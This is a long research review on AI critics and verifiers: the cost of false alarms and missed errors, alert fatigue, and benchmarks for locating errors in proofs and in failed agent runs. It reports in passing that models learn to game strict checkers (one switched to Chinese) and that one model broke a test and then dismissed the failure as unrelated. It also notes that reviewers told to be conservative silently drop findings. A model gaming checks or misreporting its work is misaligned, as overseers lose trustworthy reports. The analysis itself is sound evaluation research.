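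Random mistakes do less harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short programs and inverted every verdict in a random 20% of the groups of attempts. The final score was within about one percentage point of the score with correct verdicts, though given the uncertainty the loss could be nearly three points. When a small language model judged the programs in place of real tests, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 with the tests. A critic is also a language model, so its mistakes probably resemble the small model's more than the random ones. Plesner and colleagues caution that their experiments cannot show whether precision or recall matters more in general.

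Over-sensitivity in training also causes problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that a checker that rejects valid answers deprives the model of the signal it learns from. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. Models also learn to work around an overly strict checker. One began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. OpenAI has a similar reason for not using one critic for both jobs. A model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive critic may become overly cautious or stylised, which frustrates the people who read its work.

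The argument for over-sensitive training checks therefore seems to justify preferring false alarms to missed errors, but not ignoring false alarms. It also assumes that the critic keeps catching errors as the model improves. In one study from the survey, the share of wrong answers that a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them became stronger.

### Estimating the terms

The probabilities and costs in the table were given, but a real critic has to estimate them, and modest mistakes can change which findings it should report. If B has a 20% chance of being correct instead of 30%, its value falls from 38 to 12. C and D together are worth 21.25, so the reader should check them instead. This is true whenever B's chance is below about 24%. A critic therefore needs to be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the findings it gives a 30% chance turn out to be real.

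Severity matters as much and may be harder to estimate. If missing B would waste 180 minutes instead of 240, C and D again become the better choice. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) found that models could list a broad range of plausible code problems but did not reliably prioritize them as human reviewers did. It advises developers to use the list but not rely on its ranking. The mismatch doesn't prove that the models were wrong, since human reviewers can misjudge severity too. But a critic will have trouble saving readers time if they disagree with its ranking.

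Even V is hard to predict. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict how long programmers would take to check a suggestion, and their best model explained only 13% of the variation. They dropped the full rule and estimated only the chance that a programmer would accept a suggestion. In records from 535 programmers, this would have let the tool hide a quarter of its suggestions, and the programmers would have rejected 95% of those. But they also found that choosing suggestions by their chance of acceptance could lower the quality of what was shown, because it favoured fragments over complete pieces of code. A critic tuned to produce findings that people act on could similarly come to favour typos that take seconds to fix.

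The formula also counts harm only from false findings, but someone can do harm while acting on a true one. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes such a case. One model had correctly fixed a colour bug in a web browser. A reviewer model fairly noted that the fix had no tests. A third, weaker model added the tests, but it also rewrote the rounding and broke an existing test, then dismissed the failure as unrelated.

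Imbue ran its reviewer on 15 patches that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues with eight of them, mostly missing tests, and acting on the comments broke one patch. This sample is too small to estimate a rate, but the result suggests that S should be the saving after allowing for bad repairs. A commenter on the technology news site LWN (2026) gave the hypothetical example of a reviewer that catches half the bugs in the code but makes the code worse, because its other comments lead developers to introduce twice as many.

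### Findings that overlap

Adding up the values of A and B assumes that each is worth the same whether or not the reader sees the other, which is often false. In the town report, step 9 only repeated the wrong number from step 7, so a critic that reports both has counted the same saving twice. *BitsAI-CR* (2025), which describes a code reviewer at ByteDance, handles the simplest case by grouping comments with similar wording and keeping one from each group at random. But comments on two symptoms of the same fault can be worded differently, and a random choice may keep a symptom and drop the cause.

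The opposite problem arises when findings matter only together, as with the forecast built on 100 slightly inflated estimates. The rule would discard all 100 findings one by one, unless the critic reported the shared bias as a single finding.

Agreement between critics can also be a poor guide to which errors matter. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) scores each comment, drops the low scorers, keeps the top few and then removes any comment that only one of its reviewer models made. This should remove many false findings. But suppose three reviewers work independently, and each has a 90% chance of catching an obvious error and a 30% chance of catching a subtle one. At least two will catch the obvious error 97% of the time. At least one will catch the subtle error 66% of the time, but two or more will catch it only 22% of the time. So in two thirds of the cases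 where a reviewer catches the subtle error, the filter removes it, however serious it is.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence of truth than it appears, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### What false alarms do to readers

The examples assumed that every false alarm wastes 20 minutes. If false alarms also make readers less willing to check later findings, the loss is larger and harder to see. Suppose each false finding leads the reader to ignore one later finding as valuable as A. F then rises from 20 minutes to 116, and the value of B falls from 38 to about −29. The case for reporting B therefore depends on readers continuing to pay attention even when seven in ten such findings are false.

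Research on alarms gives some reason to doubt that they can. Designers of safety systems usually set the threshold low to avoid missing anything, and most of the resulting alarms are false. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, operators then trust the alarm less, react more slowly and respond less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf phenomenon. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* describes an extreme case from 2016, when three fishermen drowned off Scotland after their boat flooded. The crew had switched off the flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them.

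The best figures come from medicine, where software reminds doctors of overdue tests and warns them of dangerous drug combinations. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.6 million alerts to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners. These clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not fall over time, so clinicians seem to have accepted fewer reminders because there were too many and they were repetitive, not simply because they grew used to them.

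The study compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug warnings also accepted more reminders, which goes against the simple account. Still, the study gives a critic a reason to limit the number of findings in each review and avoid repetition, even if every finding is true.

Other evidence on false alarms is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that drivers ignored warnings from both more and less reliable systems, and cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally at different false-alarm rates. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid less than roughly 70–75% reliable may be worse than none. That range measures how often an aid is right overall, including when it stays silent, so it is not a minimum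 precision for critics. Unlike a siren, a critic's findings also come with reasons, which a reader can sometimes dismiss at a glance.

A lack of complaints doesn't show that readers are well served, either. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no alert fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them.

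### Keeping grave suspicions in view

A critic that suppresses unlikely findings may suppress the worst error in the work. This objection applies to filters based only on probability or agreement, but not to OpenAI's rule, in which the threshold falls as the stakes rise. With V at 10 and F at 20, a fault that would waste 100 hours is worth reporting if there is a 0.5% chance that it is real. However, a critic that exaggerates the stakes can use this rule to justify reporting almost anything, and a low threshold produces more of the false alarms that wear readers out.

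Suppression is also hard to notice. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that a reviewer told to "be conservative" may investigate the code thoroughly, find bugs and then leave out those it judges below the bar. Its measured recall can fall even though it has become better at finding bugs. The guide recommends asking the model to report every finding with a confidence and a severity, then filtering the findings in a separate step. If one pass must do both, the guide recommends a concrete threshold, such as reporting any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour or a failed test. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* repeats this advice. Neither guide gives figures for how much separating the steps helps, but it at least leaves a record of what the filter removed.

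A separate step can also check a doubtful finding before a person sees it. If a machine could settle whether B is real, the reader would see it only in the 30% of cases where it is, and would then gain 240 minutes for 20 minutes of checking. The expected value would rise from 38 minutes to 0.3 × 220, or 66 minutes, before subtracting the cost of computing. Trębacz and colleagues found that giving their reviewer more computation mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. Their test contained only problems that people had already identified, so it gives little evidence about errors that only the reviewer would find. Anthropic's code-review service also checks candidate findings against the code's behaviour, then removes duplicates and ranks the rest by severity.

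Teams can also set the threshold themselves. They can instruct OpenAI's reviewer to report anything from only the most critical problems to as many problems as possible. OpenAI had also measured this trade-off in an earlier critic, CriticGPT. In Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a team's technical lead writes a file that defines which findings are important, which are nitpicks and what to skip. This lets people who know what the work is for judge severity, but the file doesn't help with kinds of error that nobody thought to include.

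A team could keep a separate list, with its own time limit, for grave but uncertain findings. B would go on that list, marked as having a 30% chance of being real, while A, C and D filled the ordinary review. The reader would expect most entries on the list to be false, so a false one should do less damage to trust in the rest. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* offers some indirect support. In a simulated search for mines, false alarms reduced people's trust in a detection system when nobody had told them how many to expect, and the study recommends telling them. But people who used the version with many false alarms did worse than people who searched without the system. The list would therefore have to be short, and someone would need time to check it, or it could end up like the alarm on the fishing boat.

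## Tests on annotated reasoning and proofs: finding the first error

To measure how often a critic is right, researchers need work whose errors are already known. They usually have a model solve problems, then split its solutions into steps and pay experts to label the steps as right or wrong. They score a critic by how closely its verdicts on the same solutions match the labels.

Many tests use only the earliest wrong step, a practice that began with training data. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested whether feedback on steps trains a better checker than feedback on final answers. The team collected about 800,000 step labels on model-written solutions to mathematics problems, a dataset called PRM800K. Labellers stopped at the first error, which saved money. It also made the comparison fairer, because both kinds of feedback then show that a wrong solution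 contains a mistake, and the step labels add only its location.

ProcessBench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether a critic can find the first error in a solution to a mathematics problem. The problems range from school arithmetic to olympiad level. The critic gives the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right.

On such a test, a critic of the town's electricity report would get full marks for reporting that step 2 miscounts the buildings, and none for reporting that step 7 uses the wrong year.

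### How the scores treat error-free work

Let a be the share of error-free solutions for which the critic correctly reports no error, and b the share of flawed solutions for which it names exactly the right step. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the two:

2ab / (a + b).

The score is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on error-free solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. On a flawed solution, the critic must name the exact step where the first error occurs, and naming an adjacent step gets no credit. A critic that never reports an error is 100% accurate on error-free solutions and 0% accurate on flawed ones, so it scores zero, where a simple average would give it 50. A critic with accuracies of 90% and 30% scores 45. The two accuracies count equally even when a test has few error-free solutions. If it has only twenty, each false alarm lowers the critic's accuracy on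 them by five percentage points.

The same formula works when a critic labels every step, where a is the share of sound steps it accepts and b is the share of wrong steps it rejects. ProcessBench calls the result an F1 score, although that name normally refers to a combination of precision and recall. Later researchers call it "balanced F1" to avoid confusion and call the simple average of a and b "balanced accuracy".

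For step labels, balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, where J is the quantity from the theory of training with imperfect checkers. Like J, it can be compared between tests but doesn't show a critic's precision.

### Reasoning that corrects itself

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought in which it may try an approach, notice a mistake and go back. He, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test, DeltaBench, from 1,236 such chains in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote the chains in response to questions on mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and general reasoning.

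The chains average about 4,400 tokens. Labelling every step would have taken too long, so GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, about 16 per chain, each with its own sub-task. Annotators with postgraduate degrees recorded whether each section was useful, whether it contained an error, and whether the model reconsidered its work there and was right to do so. For each error, they also recorded the step where it began, an explanation and a correction. Automatic checks had first selected chains that probably contained errors, which saved the annotators time but made the test less informative about how critics treat chains without errors.

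The best critic, GPT-4-turbo-128k, reached an F1 score of 40.8%. Models built for reasoning had no advantage, and o1-preview did worse than the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. These results are from early 2025, and developers have since replaced the models several times.

One of the annotated examples shows a problem with using the first error as the target. The task is to find the probability that sides of length 1, x and y form a triangle, where x and y are random numbers between 0 and 3. Three conditions must hold, and at step 21 the model's solution wrongly treats one of them, x + y > 1, as always true. Dropping this condition gives 5/9 instead of the correct answer, 1/2.

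Now suppose that at step 40 the model had tried x = y = 0.3, found that the sides don't meet and restored the condition. The answer would be right, but the first error would still be at step 21. If an arithmetic slip at step 50 then made the answer wrong, a first-error test would give no credit to a critic that named step 50. The longer a model spends trying things out, the more of its early errors will be corrected later and leave the answer unharmed.

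In about 68% of the chains in DeltaBench, no reflection led to the right answer. (The paper's introduction gives this as a share of reflections, but its chart counts chains.) So a critic couldn't safely assume that the model had repaired its early errors, either. It would have to check whether any later steps still depended on each error.

DeltaBench scores critics on every faulty section, so a critic can earn credit for finding an error after the first. But it gives equal weight to a faulty section that the model later corrected and one that made the final answer wrong.

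### Proofs by frontier models

Olympiad proofs suit first-error tests better, because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem. After the researchers removed badly formatted answers, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained.

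Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, labelled every step with the official solution available. Three rounds of review followed, and the work took more than 500 hours in total, or about 16 minutes per step. The annotators found 780 steps wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

Two rules made the labels strict. A step had to be justified as well as true, so "X follows from Y" counted as wrong if the solution hadn't established Y. Any step that relied on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong. Step 9 of the town report, which only repeated the wrong figure, would be wrong under the second rule.

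The second rule affects what recall means. Suppose a ten-step proof goes wrong at step 4 and every later step depends on that mistake, so the labels mark seven steps as wrong. A critic that reports only step 4 has identified the source of all seven errors, but its recall is one seventh.

The researchers tested 29 critics on three tasks: labelling every step, deciding whether a solution contained any error, and naming the first wrong step. The table gives balanced F1 scores for six of the critics, as of October 2025.

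| Critic | Every step | Any error? | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

All six critics were better at detecting that a proof was flawed than at locating its first error. Part of the gap comes from how they were asked for that error. Deriving it from a critic's labels for all the steps, instead of asking for it directly, raised GPT-5's score to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 62.8, but lowered the scores of some weaker models. GPT-5's score was still well below the 89.5 it got, from the same labels, for detecting that an error existed, so it presumably rejected some flawed proofs because of the wrong step.

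Weak critics failed mainly by approving nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B's scores imply that it passed about 98% of the error-free solutions and found the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, when asked directly for the first error, must have reported one in nearly half of the error-free solutions. We can infer this from its scores because its balanced accuracy and balanced F1 were identical, which happens only if a critic is equally accurate on error-free and flawed solutions.

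### The fall from 78.3 to 37.3

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a process reward model, which gives each step a numerical score instead of writing a critique. It scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, among the best results there, but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B fell further, from 58.0 to 2.5.

A critic that tossed a coin to decide whether a solution had an error, and then picked one of its nine or so steps at random, would score about 10 on this task. Pandit and colleagues put random guessing at 50, which is right for a yes-or-no label but too high here, so they describe the process reward model's 37.3 as well below chance. The model had some ability to find errors in these proofs, though much less than you would expect from its ProcessBench score.

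Several differences between the tests could have caused the fall, and their effects are hard to separate. Hard2Verify has harder problems, solutions written by stronger models, and a stricter standard of justification. About 78% of its samples are open-ended, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench, so a critic can less often use a known final answer to judge the working. The lack of a final answer may affect process reward models most, because they typically estimate whether a step could still lead to a correct answer rather than whether the step is valid.

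ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, used as a critic, accepted two steps that fail the strict standard. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they were equal at a single point. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases and left one out. Both errors are omissions, and the text around them reads like a proof.

### More computation, and checking one's own work

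Critics scored higher when they reasoned for longer. On the step-labelling task, gpt-oss-120B improved from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest, and gpt-oss-20B improved from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5's score rose by about 12% in relative terms.

The researchers sampled gpt-oss-20B 4 to 16 times at its lowest reasoning effort and took a majority vote on each step, but the score hardly changed. They suggest that a critic has to work through the steps in order, so one careful reading works better than several hurried ones. Voting may also be a poor way to combine the readings, since it discards subtle errors found in only a few of them, as agreement filters in code review do.

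The results on self-checking are less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, so it seems to accept its own style of argument more readily. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models'. But GPT-5 did worst on Gemini's solutions as well, so Gemini's mistakes may be harder to spot. In DeltaBench, DeepSeek-R1 was 36% worse at criticizing its own chains than those of other models. A team that has a model check its own work should expect somewhat worse checking, though neither study shows how much of this comes from the model having the same blind spots when it checks as when it writes.

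Pandit and colleagues also tested whether checking is easier than solving. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model got right as a solver with the share of its own steps it labelled correctly as a critic. The critic's share was nearly always higher, which makes them optimistic that a critic can be weaker than the model it checks.

This comparison is a weak test. If a critic approves every step, the share of steps it labels correctly equals the share that are right, and any real skill at spotting errors makes the first share larger. The result therefore shows that the models did better than approving everything, but not whether a weaker model can check a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, largely failed to find the errors in the other two models' proofs.

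### Rewriting a proof as separate blocks

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, because each statement has one meaning and each lemma can be checked separately. Translating research mathematics into such a language can take experts months or years. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate lemmas but does not use a formal language.

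Their method has a language model rewrite the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, as a series of blocks. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that leads from one to the other. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model rewrites the proof with instructions not to repair or strengthen anything. It then compares each block with the original and, if they differ in meaning, tries again, up to three attempts in all.
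2. The model checks each block on its own, assuming that the results the block cites are true. It must also confirm that the block meets the conditions of those results. If it objects, it says whether the fault is a genuine gap, an acceptable omission or something an author could fix locally.
3. The model, now acting as what the researchers call a calibrator, receives all the objections along with the original proof. It decides which are real errors and which come from the rewriting, looks for errors the block checks missed, and marks the faulty steps in the original.
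4. The whole process runs several times. A step counts as wrong if any run marks it.

One example, from a proof of an olympiad problem, shows what the blocks are for. An early lemma states that a set S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later part of the proof treats this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, but the set {2, −3} satisfies the first statement and not the second. The two statements sound alike, and in a long proof they are far apart. The blocks show the checker the lemma's exact wording next to the argument that cites it.

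There is also a theoretical reason to expect an improvement. Language models tend to do worse as they read more, and if the blocks are short and not deeply nested, the text needed for one check doesn't grow with the length of the proof. In the theory of debate, a judge who checks a single step has the same advantage. Here, though, a model checks every block, and a mistake in any one check can make the verdict wrong.

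### Precision, recall and coverage

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on Hard2Verify, using GPT-5.4 mini for every stage. The baseline was the same model reading the whole solution and labelling its steps in one pass. They measured precision and recall against the experts' step labels.

The researchers also measured coverage, the share of flawed proofs in which the critic flagged every wrong step. This can differ a lot from recall. Suppose three proofs have one, one and eight wrong steps, and a critic flags all eight in the third proof and nothing in the other two. Its recall is 80%, but its coverage is 33%. A critic could get perfect coverage by flagging every step, so they also counted false errors per proof.

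With eight runs, both methods found about the same share of the wrong steps, around 90%. The block method helped on these proofs mostly by reporting fewer false errors per proof, and its precision was higher at any given recall.

Counting a step as wrong if any run flags it keeps flags that a majority vote would discard. If one run has a 30% chance of catching an error, at least one of eight independent runs will catch it 94% of the time. But a sound step that each run wrongly flags 5% of the time would also be flagged 34% of the time. More runs raise recall and lower precision, so users can choose the number of runs according to which they need more.

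The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing the check that the rewritten proof matches the original lowered performance slightly and cut the cost by about a quarter. Removing the calibrator hurt performance far more. The method then accepted every objection from the block checks, only looking up the matching step, and did worse than the simple baseline. Splitting up a proof produces many objections, and the method beats a single reading only if it sorts them afterwards.

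This somewhat supports Anthropic's advice to have a model list all its findings first and filter them in a separate step. But the calibrator also regrades every step of the original and can add errors to the list, so part of the gain may come from a second reading.

Splitting without rewriting also did poorly. The researchers gave the model one original step at a time, with the full solution for reference. This used about as many calls as the block method, and the flags were more often correct. But it took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the baseline's recall after one call.

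### Errors in published papers

Competition proofs are short. Barkallah and colleagues built a harder test, ArxivMathGradingBench, from mathematics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in the first seven months of 2025. They chose papers whose authors had later posted a corrected version with a note naming the faulty lemma or theorem. The critic reads the uncorrected version and lists the locations of errors, and another model decides whether any of them match the note. Barkallah and colleagues report a set of 100 papers with 109 known errors, but where they explain how they built the test, they describe a final set of 35.

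Both methods missed about half of the known errors, even with eight runs. The block method found more known errors than the baseline, found all of them in a larger share of the papers, and reported fewer errors that matched no known error. Both methods still reported several unmatched errors per paper. Some of these may be real, since authors disclose only the mistakes they know about and choose to mention. The measured precision is therefore a lower bound, and we can't tell from these labels how far it is below the true precision.

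The authors' notes also show how much errors of the same kind can differ in importance. One note says that a calculation in a lemma has been corrected and the main results are unchanged. Another says that a lemma's proof is wrong, that this affects the main result, and that the author no longer knows whether the result is true. A critic gets the same credit for finding either error. The test therefore measures whether a critic finds errors but not whether it can pick out the decisive ones, even on research papers, where a referee would care most about the difference.

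### Re-examining every alleged flaw

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) asks a model to write out each step of a proof in full, following the proof author's reasoning, rather than to look for mistakes. If the model cannot write out a step, that step may have a gap.

Every step starts as "open". The model writes a longer version of the step and lists separately what it takes from the proof itself, what it takes from elsewhere in mathematics, and what is too basic to need support. Each outside result needs a proof or an exact source. If everything is correct, the step becomes "verified". To mark it "flawed", the model must identify a specific error, such as a false statement or a theorem applied where its conditions don't hold. If the model only fails to complete a difficult step, the step stays open.

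In a confirmation phase, the model then rechecks whether each alleged flaw is a real mathematical error or only a complaint about wording or an unstated convention. If it is only a complaint, the step goes back to open. The method rejects a proof as soon as it confirms a flaw, or after five attempts in a row without progress. It accepts a proof only when every step is verified.

Sun tried this on 21 AI-written proofs for FirstProof, a set of research-level problems posed by mathematicians. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 flawed. A method got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it also identified a step that was wrong. The figures are averages over three runs.

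| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Strict step-level verification | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The strict method rejected every flawed proof, including one that the other three methods accepted. But it judged no more proofs correctly overall than the same model reading one sentence at a time, because it caught one more flawed proof and rejected one more valid one. With 21 proofs, a difference of one either way is very weak evidence about which method is better.

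The three valid proofs that the model failed to verify are more informative than the totals. One concerned a subgroup that specialists in the field take to be "linear" by convention. The proof didn't state this and the general definition doesn't guarantee it, so the model did not assume it. The model accepted the proof when Sun supplied the reference solution. The other two proofs answered a problem in which a matrix could technically have zeros on its diagonal, which would make a later division impossible, but experts know that the entries are positive in practice.

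Sun calls these rejections pedantic, and for a specialist they are, but a student reading the same proof might be glad to learn of the missing assumption. The rejections also show how much a critic's score depends on the labeling standard. Hard2Verify's annotators marked insufficiently justified steps as wrong, while the FirstProof experts let these omissions pass. A critic tuned to one standard would score lower under the other, even if its mathematical ability were unchanged.

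The confirmation phase was meant to prevent pedantic rejections, but it didn't prevent all of them. Sun didn't run the method without this phase, so we don't know how many it did prevent. Training is another way to reduce false findings. DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, was trained to check whether the faults named in a critique exist.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find any flaws or significant gaps, which casts doubt on the test itself. Sun suspects that the model had seen FirstProof material during training, since the problems and the discussion of them are public. Sun had discarded runs in which the logs showed the strict method coming across such material, but this check would not detect what a model had already learned in training.

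### A matching label and a useful finding

All these tests compare a critic's answer with a label. In most of them the answer is a step number, a yes or no, or the name of a lemma, and the explanation that a reader would have to act on is not scored. On ArxivMathGradingBench, a critic that flagged the right lemma for a wrong reason would get full credit. Barkallah and colleagues say that human mathematicians should check the stated reasons in future work. A referee who received such a finding might see that the reason was mistaken, conclude that the lemma was fine, and become more confident in a false result.

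The labels also come from people with much more help and time than an ordinary reader. Hard2Verify's annotators had official solutions, written guidelines, reviewers and 15 minutes per step. Whether someone without these could confirm a correct finding in two minutes, or recognize a false one, depends on the reader as well as the critic. To test this, researchers have to measure how often people or weaker models make the right decision with and without the critic's help.

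*FindTheFlaws*, which Recchia and colleagues released in 2025 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, provides five datasets for such experiments. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Each has long solutions that experts have confirmed as correct and others in which experts have marked the specific errors. The frontier models of early 2025 varied widely in how well they found the errors, and human experts did better than any of them on some tasks.

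Recchia and colleagues consider the spread in performance useful because a model that does badly on a dataset can stand in for the judge who needs help, while a stronger model acts as the critic. Because the experts have marked the errors, researchers can tell whether a real flaw or an invented one persuaded the judge.

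## Tests on failed agent runs: finding the error that caused the failure

An agent is a model that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands or changing a booking. An early error in a proof usually invalidates everything built on it, but an agent can often see that an action failed and try another. Its trajectory, the record of its reasoning, actions and observations, may therefore contain many errors that did no lasting harm. Someone who wants to repair the agent or its work needs to know which error made the run fail.

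### What makes an error decisive

Most tests take their definition of a decisive error from Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) restate it roughly as follows in *TRAJDEBUG*. A step in a failed run contains a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had the agent taken a correct action at that step, with the earlier steps unchanged and the rest of the run unfolding correctly. The earliest such step is the critical error step.

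*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) defines a decisive step formally. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Step t of a failed run is decisive if some replacement for it, with all earlier steps unchanged, gives a run τ′ with Z(τ′) = 0.

Taken literally, the formula doesn't require the original step to be wrong. If an agent began by listing the files in a folder, replacing that harmless step with a command that writes the whole solution would make step 1 count as decisive. The version in words has a different loophole, which is that it assumes every step after the corrected one also goes right. In the ten-step report on the town's electricity, if the agent counts the buildings correctly at step 2 and makes no mistakes afterwards, step 7 uses the right year and the conclusion is right, so the harmless miscount counts as decisive.

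The definition works better if we assume the agent repeats its later choices except where the correction changes them. Correcting step 2 then leaves the wrong year in place, and step 7 is the earliest step that qualifies. But an agent might book a flight for the wrong day and, through an unrelated mistake, in the wrong passenger's name. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves a useless booking, so under this assumption the run has no decisive error.

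Researchers settle such cases by convention. Qi and colleagues told their annotators to ignore mistakes that the agent later corrected or that never affected the outcome, and to choose the earliest if several mistakes caused the failure. Wang and colleagues avoided most of the difficulty when they selected runs for their benchmark, RootSE. From 364 suitable failures of coding agents, they kept the 102 with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests may come from separate mistakes. The failures in RootSE are therefore unusually clean.

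Annotators normally judge from the record alone whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. Wang and colleagues tested this in 30 of their 102 cases. Annotators wrote a corrected version of the marked step without consulting the reference solution, and the agent continued from there. All 30 runs succeeded, which suggests that such corrections would fix at least 90% of similar runs.

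This is the best evidence that the labels identify real causes. It doesn't show that the marked step was the earliest one where a correction would have worked, because the researchers report no corrections at other steps. They also report no control in which the agent resumed from the same point without help. Agents vary from run to run, so some of the 30 might have succeeded on a second try without it.

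### Fifty failed runs and 381 errors

Qi and colleagues took 50 failed runs, with 1,373 steps in total, from Who&When and another benchmark, AgentDebugBench, to see how many errors a critic has to choose between. Three computer science students checked every step and counted it as wrong only if all three agreed and could cite evidence. They found 381 local errors, an average of 7.62 per run.

The source benchmarks had already marked one critical error in each run, which left 331 others. The agent later repaired 205 of these (62%). Another 104 (31%) persisted, meaning that later steps still relied on them. The agent never repaired the remaining 22 (7%), but they were dormant because nothing depended on them. In one of these cases, an agent counted four search results as two and never used the number.

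A critic that found every error and picked one at random would therefore name the critical one about 13% of the time. If it first ruled out the repaired and dormant errors, it would have about three candidates per run and would pick the right one about a third of the time. So finding the cause may depend mostly on checking what happened to each error afterwards.

The sample can't show that failed runs usually have a single cause. Each run has one critical error because the benchmarks' labels allow only one, and some of the 104 persistent errors may have been enough alone to cause failure. The split between repaired, persistent and dormant errors is also approximate. The students' agreement about these categories was only 0.378, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Qi and colleagues say they kept a category only when all three students chose it, yet the three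 categories add up to all 331 errors, which is hard to reconcile with so much disagreement.

### Following each error to the end of the run

TrajDebug, the method that Qi and colleagues built on these findings, tracks what became of each error before choosing which one caused the failure. They illustrate it with a run from τ²-Bench, a simulated customer-service test for agents. A traveller wants to change a booking and upgrade to business class for no more than $200. Airline policy requires every flight in a booking to be in the same cabin, and upgrading both flights would cost $408. At step 25 of 49, the agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight for $152. The system then charges for two business-class flights, the traveller's gift card doesn't cover the cost, and the agent tries one payment method after another before passing the traveller to a human.

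TrajDebug examines the run in five stages:

1. It shortens the history. A language model prepares a detailed, a medium and a brief version of each step. When it examines a step, it reads that step and its neighbours in detail and the distant ones in brief.
2. It looks for errors at each step. The model may report an error only if it can quote both the wrong statement and whatever that statement contradicts, such as an instruction or an earlier observation. At step 25 it quotes the offer to upgrade one flight and the policy on cabins.
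3. It groups errors that violate the same requirement. Steps 25, 27 and 31 all break the cabin policy, so they count as one error that began at step 25. Fifteen reported errors become nine groups.
4. It sorts the groups by whether the agent resolved the error and whether the error left a trace. The trace can be an action that nobody can undo, a false belief that affects later steps or the final result, or a repair that used up more than half the run. Groups without a trace drop out, which leaves four.
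5. It chooses the cause. One remaining group began at step 13, where the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its sums, but correcting that would not have made the upgrade possible. Two others, from steps 33 and 39, are payment errors that arose only because the agent was attempting an impossible upgrade. The model picks step 25, as the human annotators did.

Requiring the critic to quote evidence should reduce false findings, and it gives a reader two short passages to compare. The requirement may work less well for omissions, where there is no faulty passage to quote. In the coding runs the researchers annotated, about 9% of the critical errors were failures to verify the work. A critic can quote the agent's claim to have finished, but it still has to notice that a check is missing.

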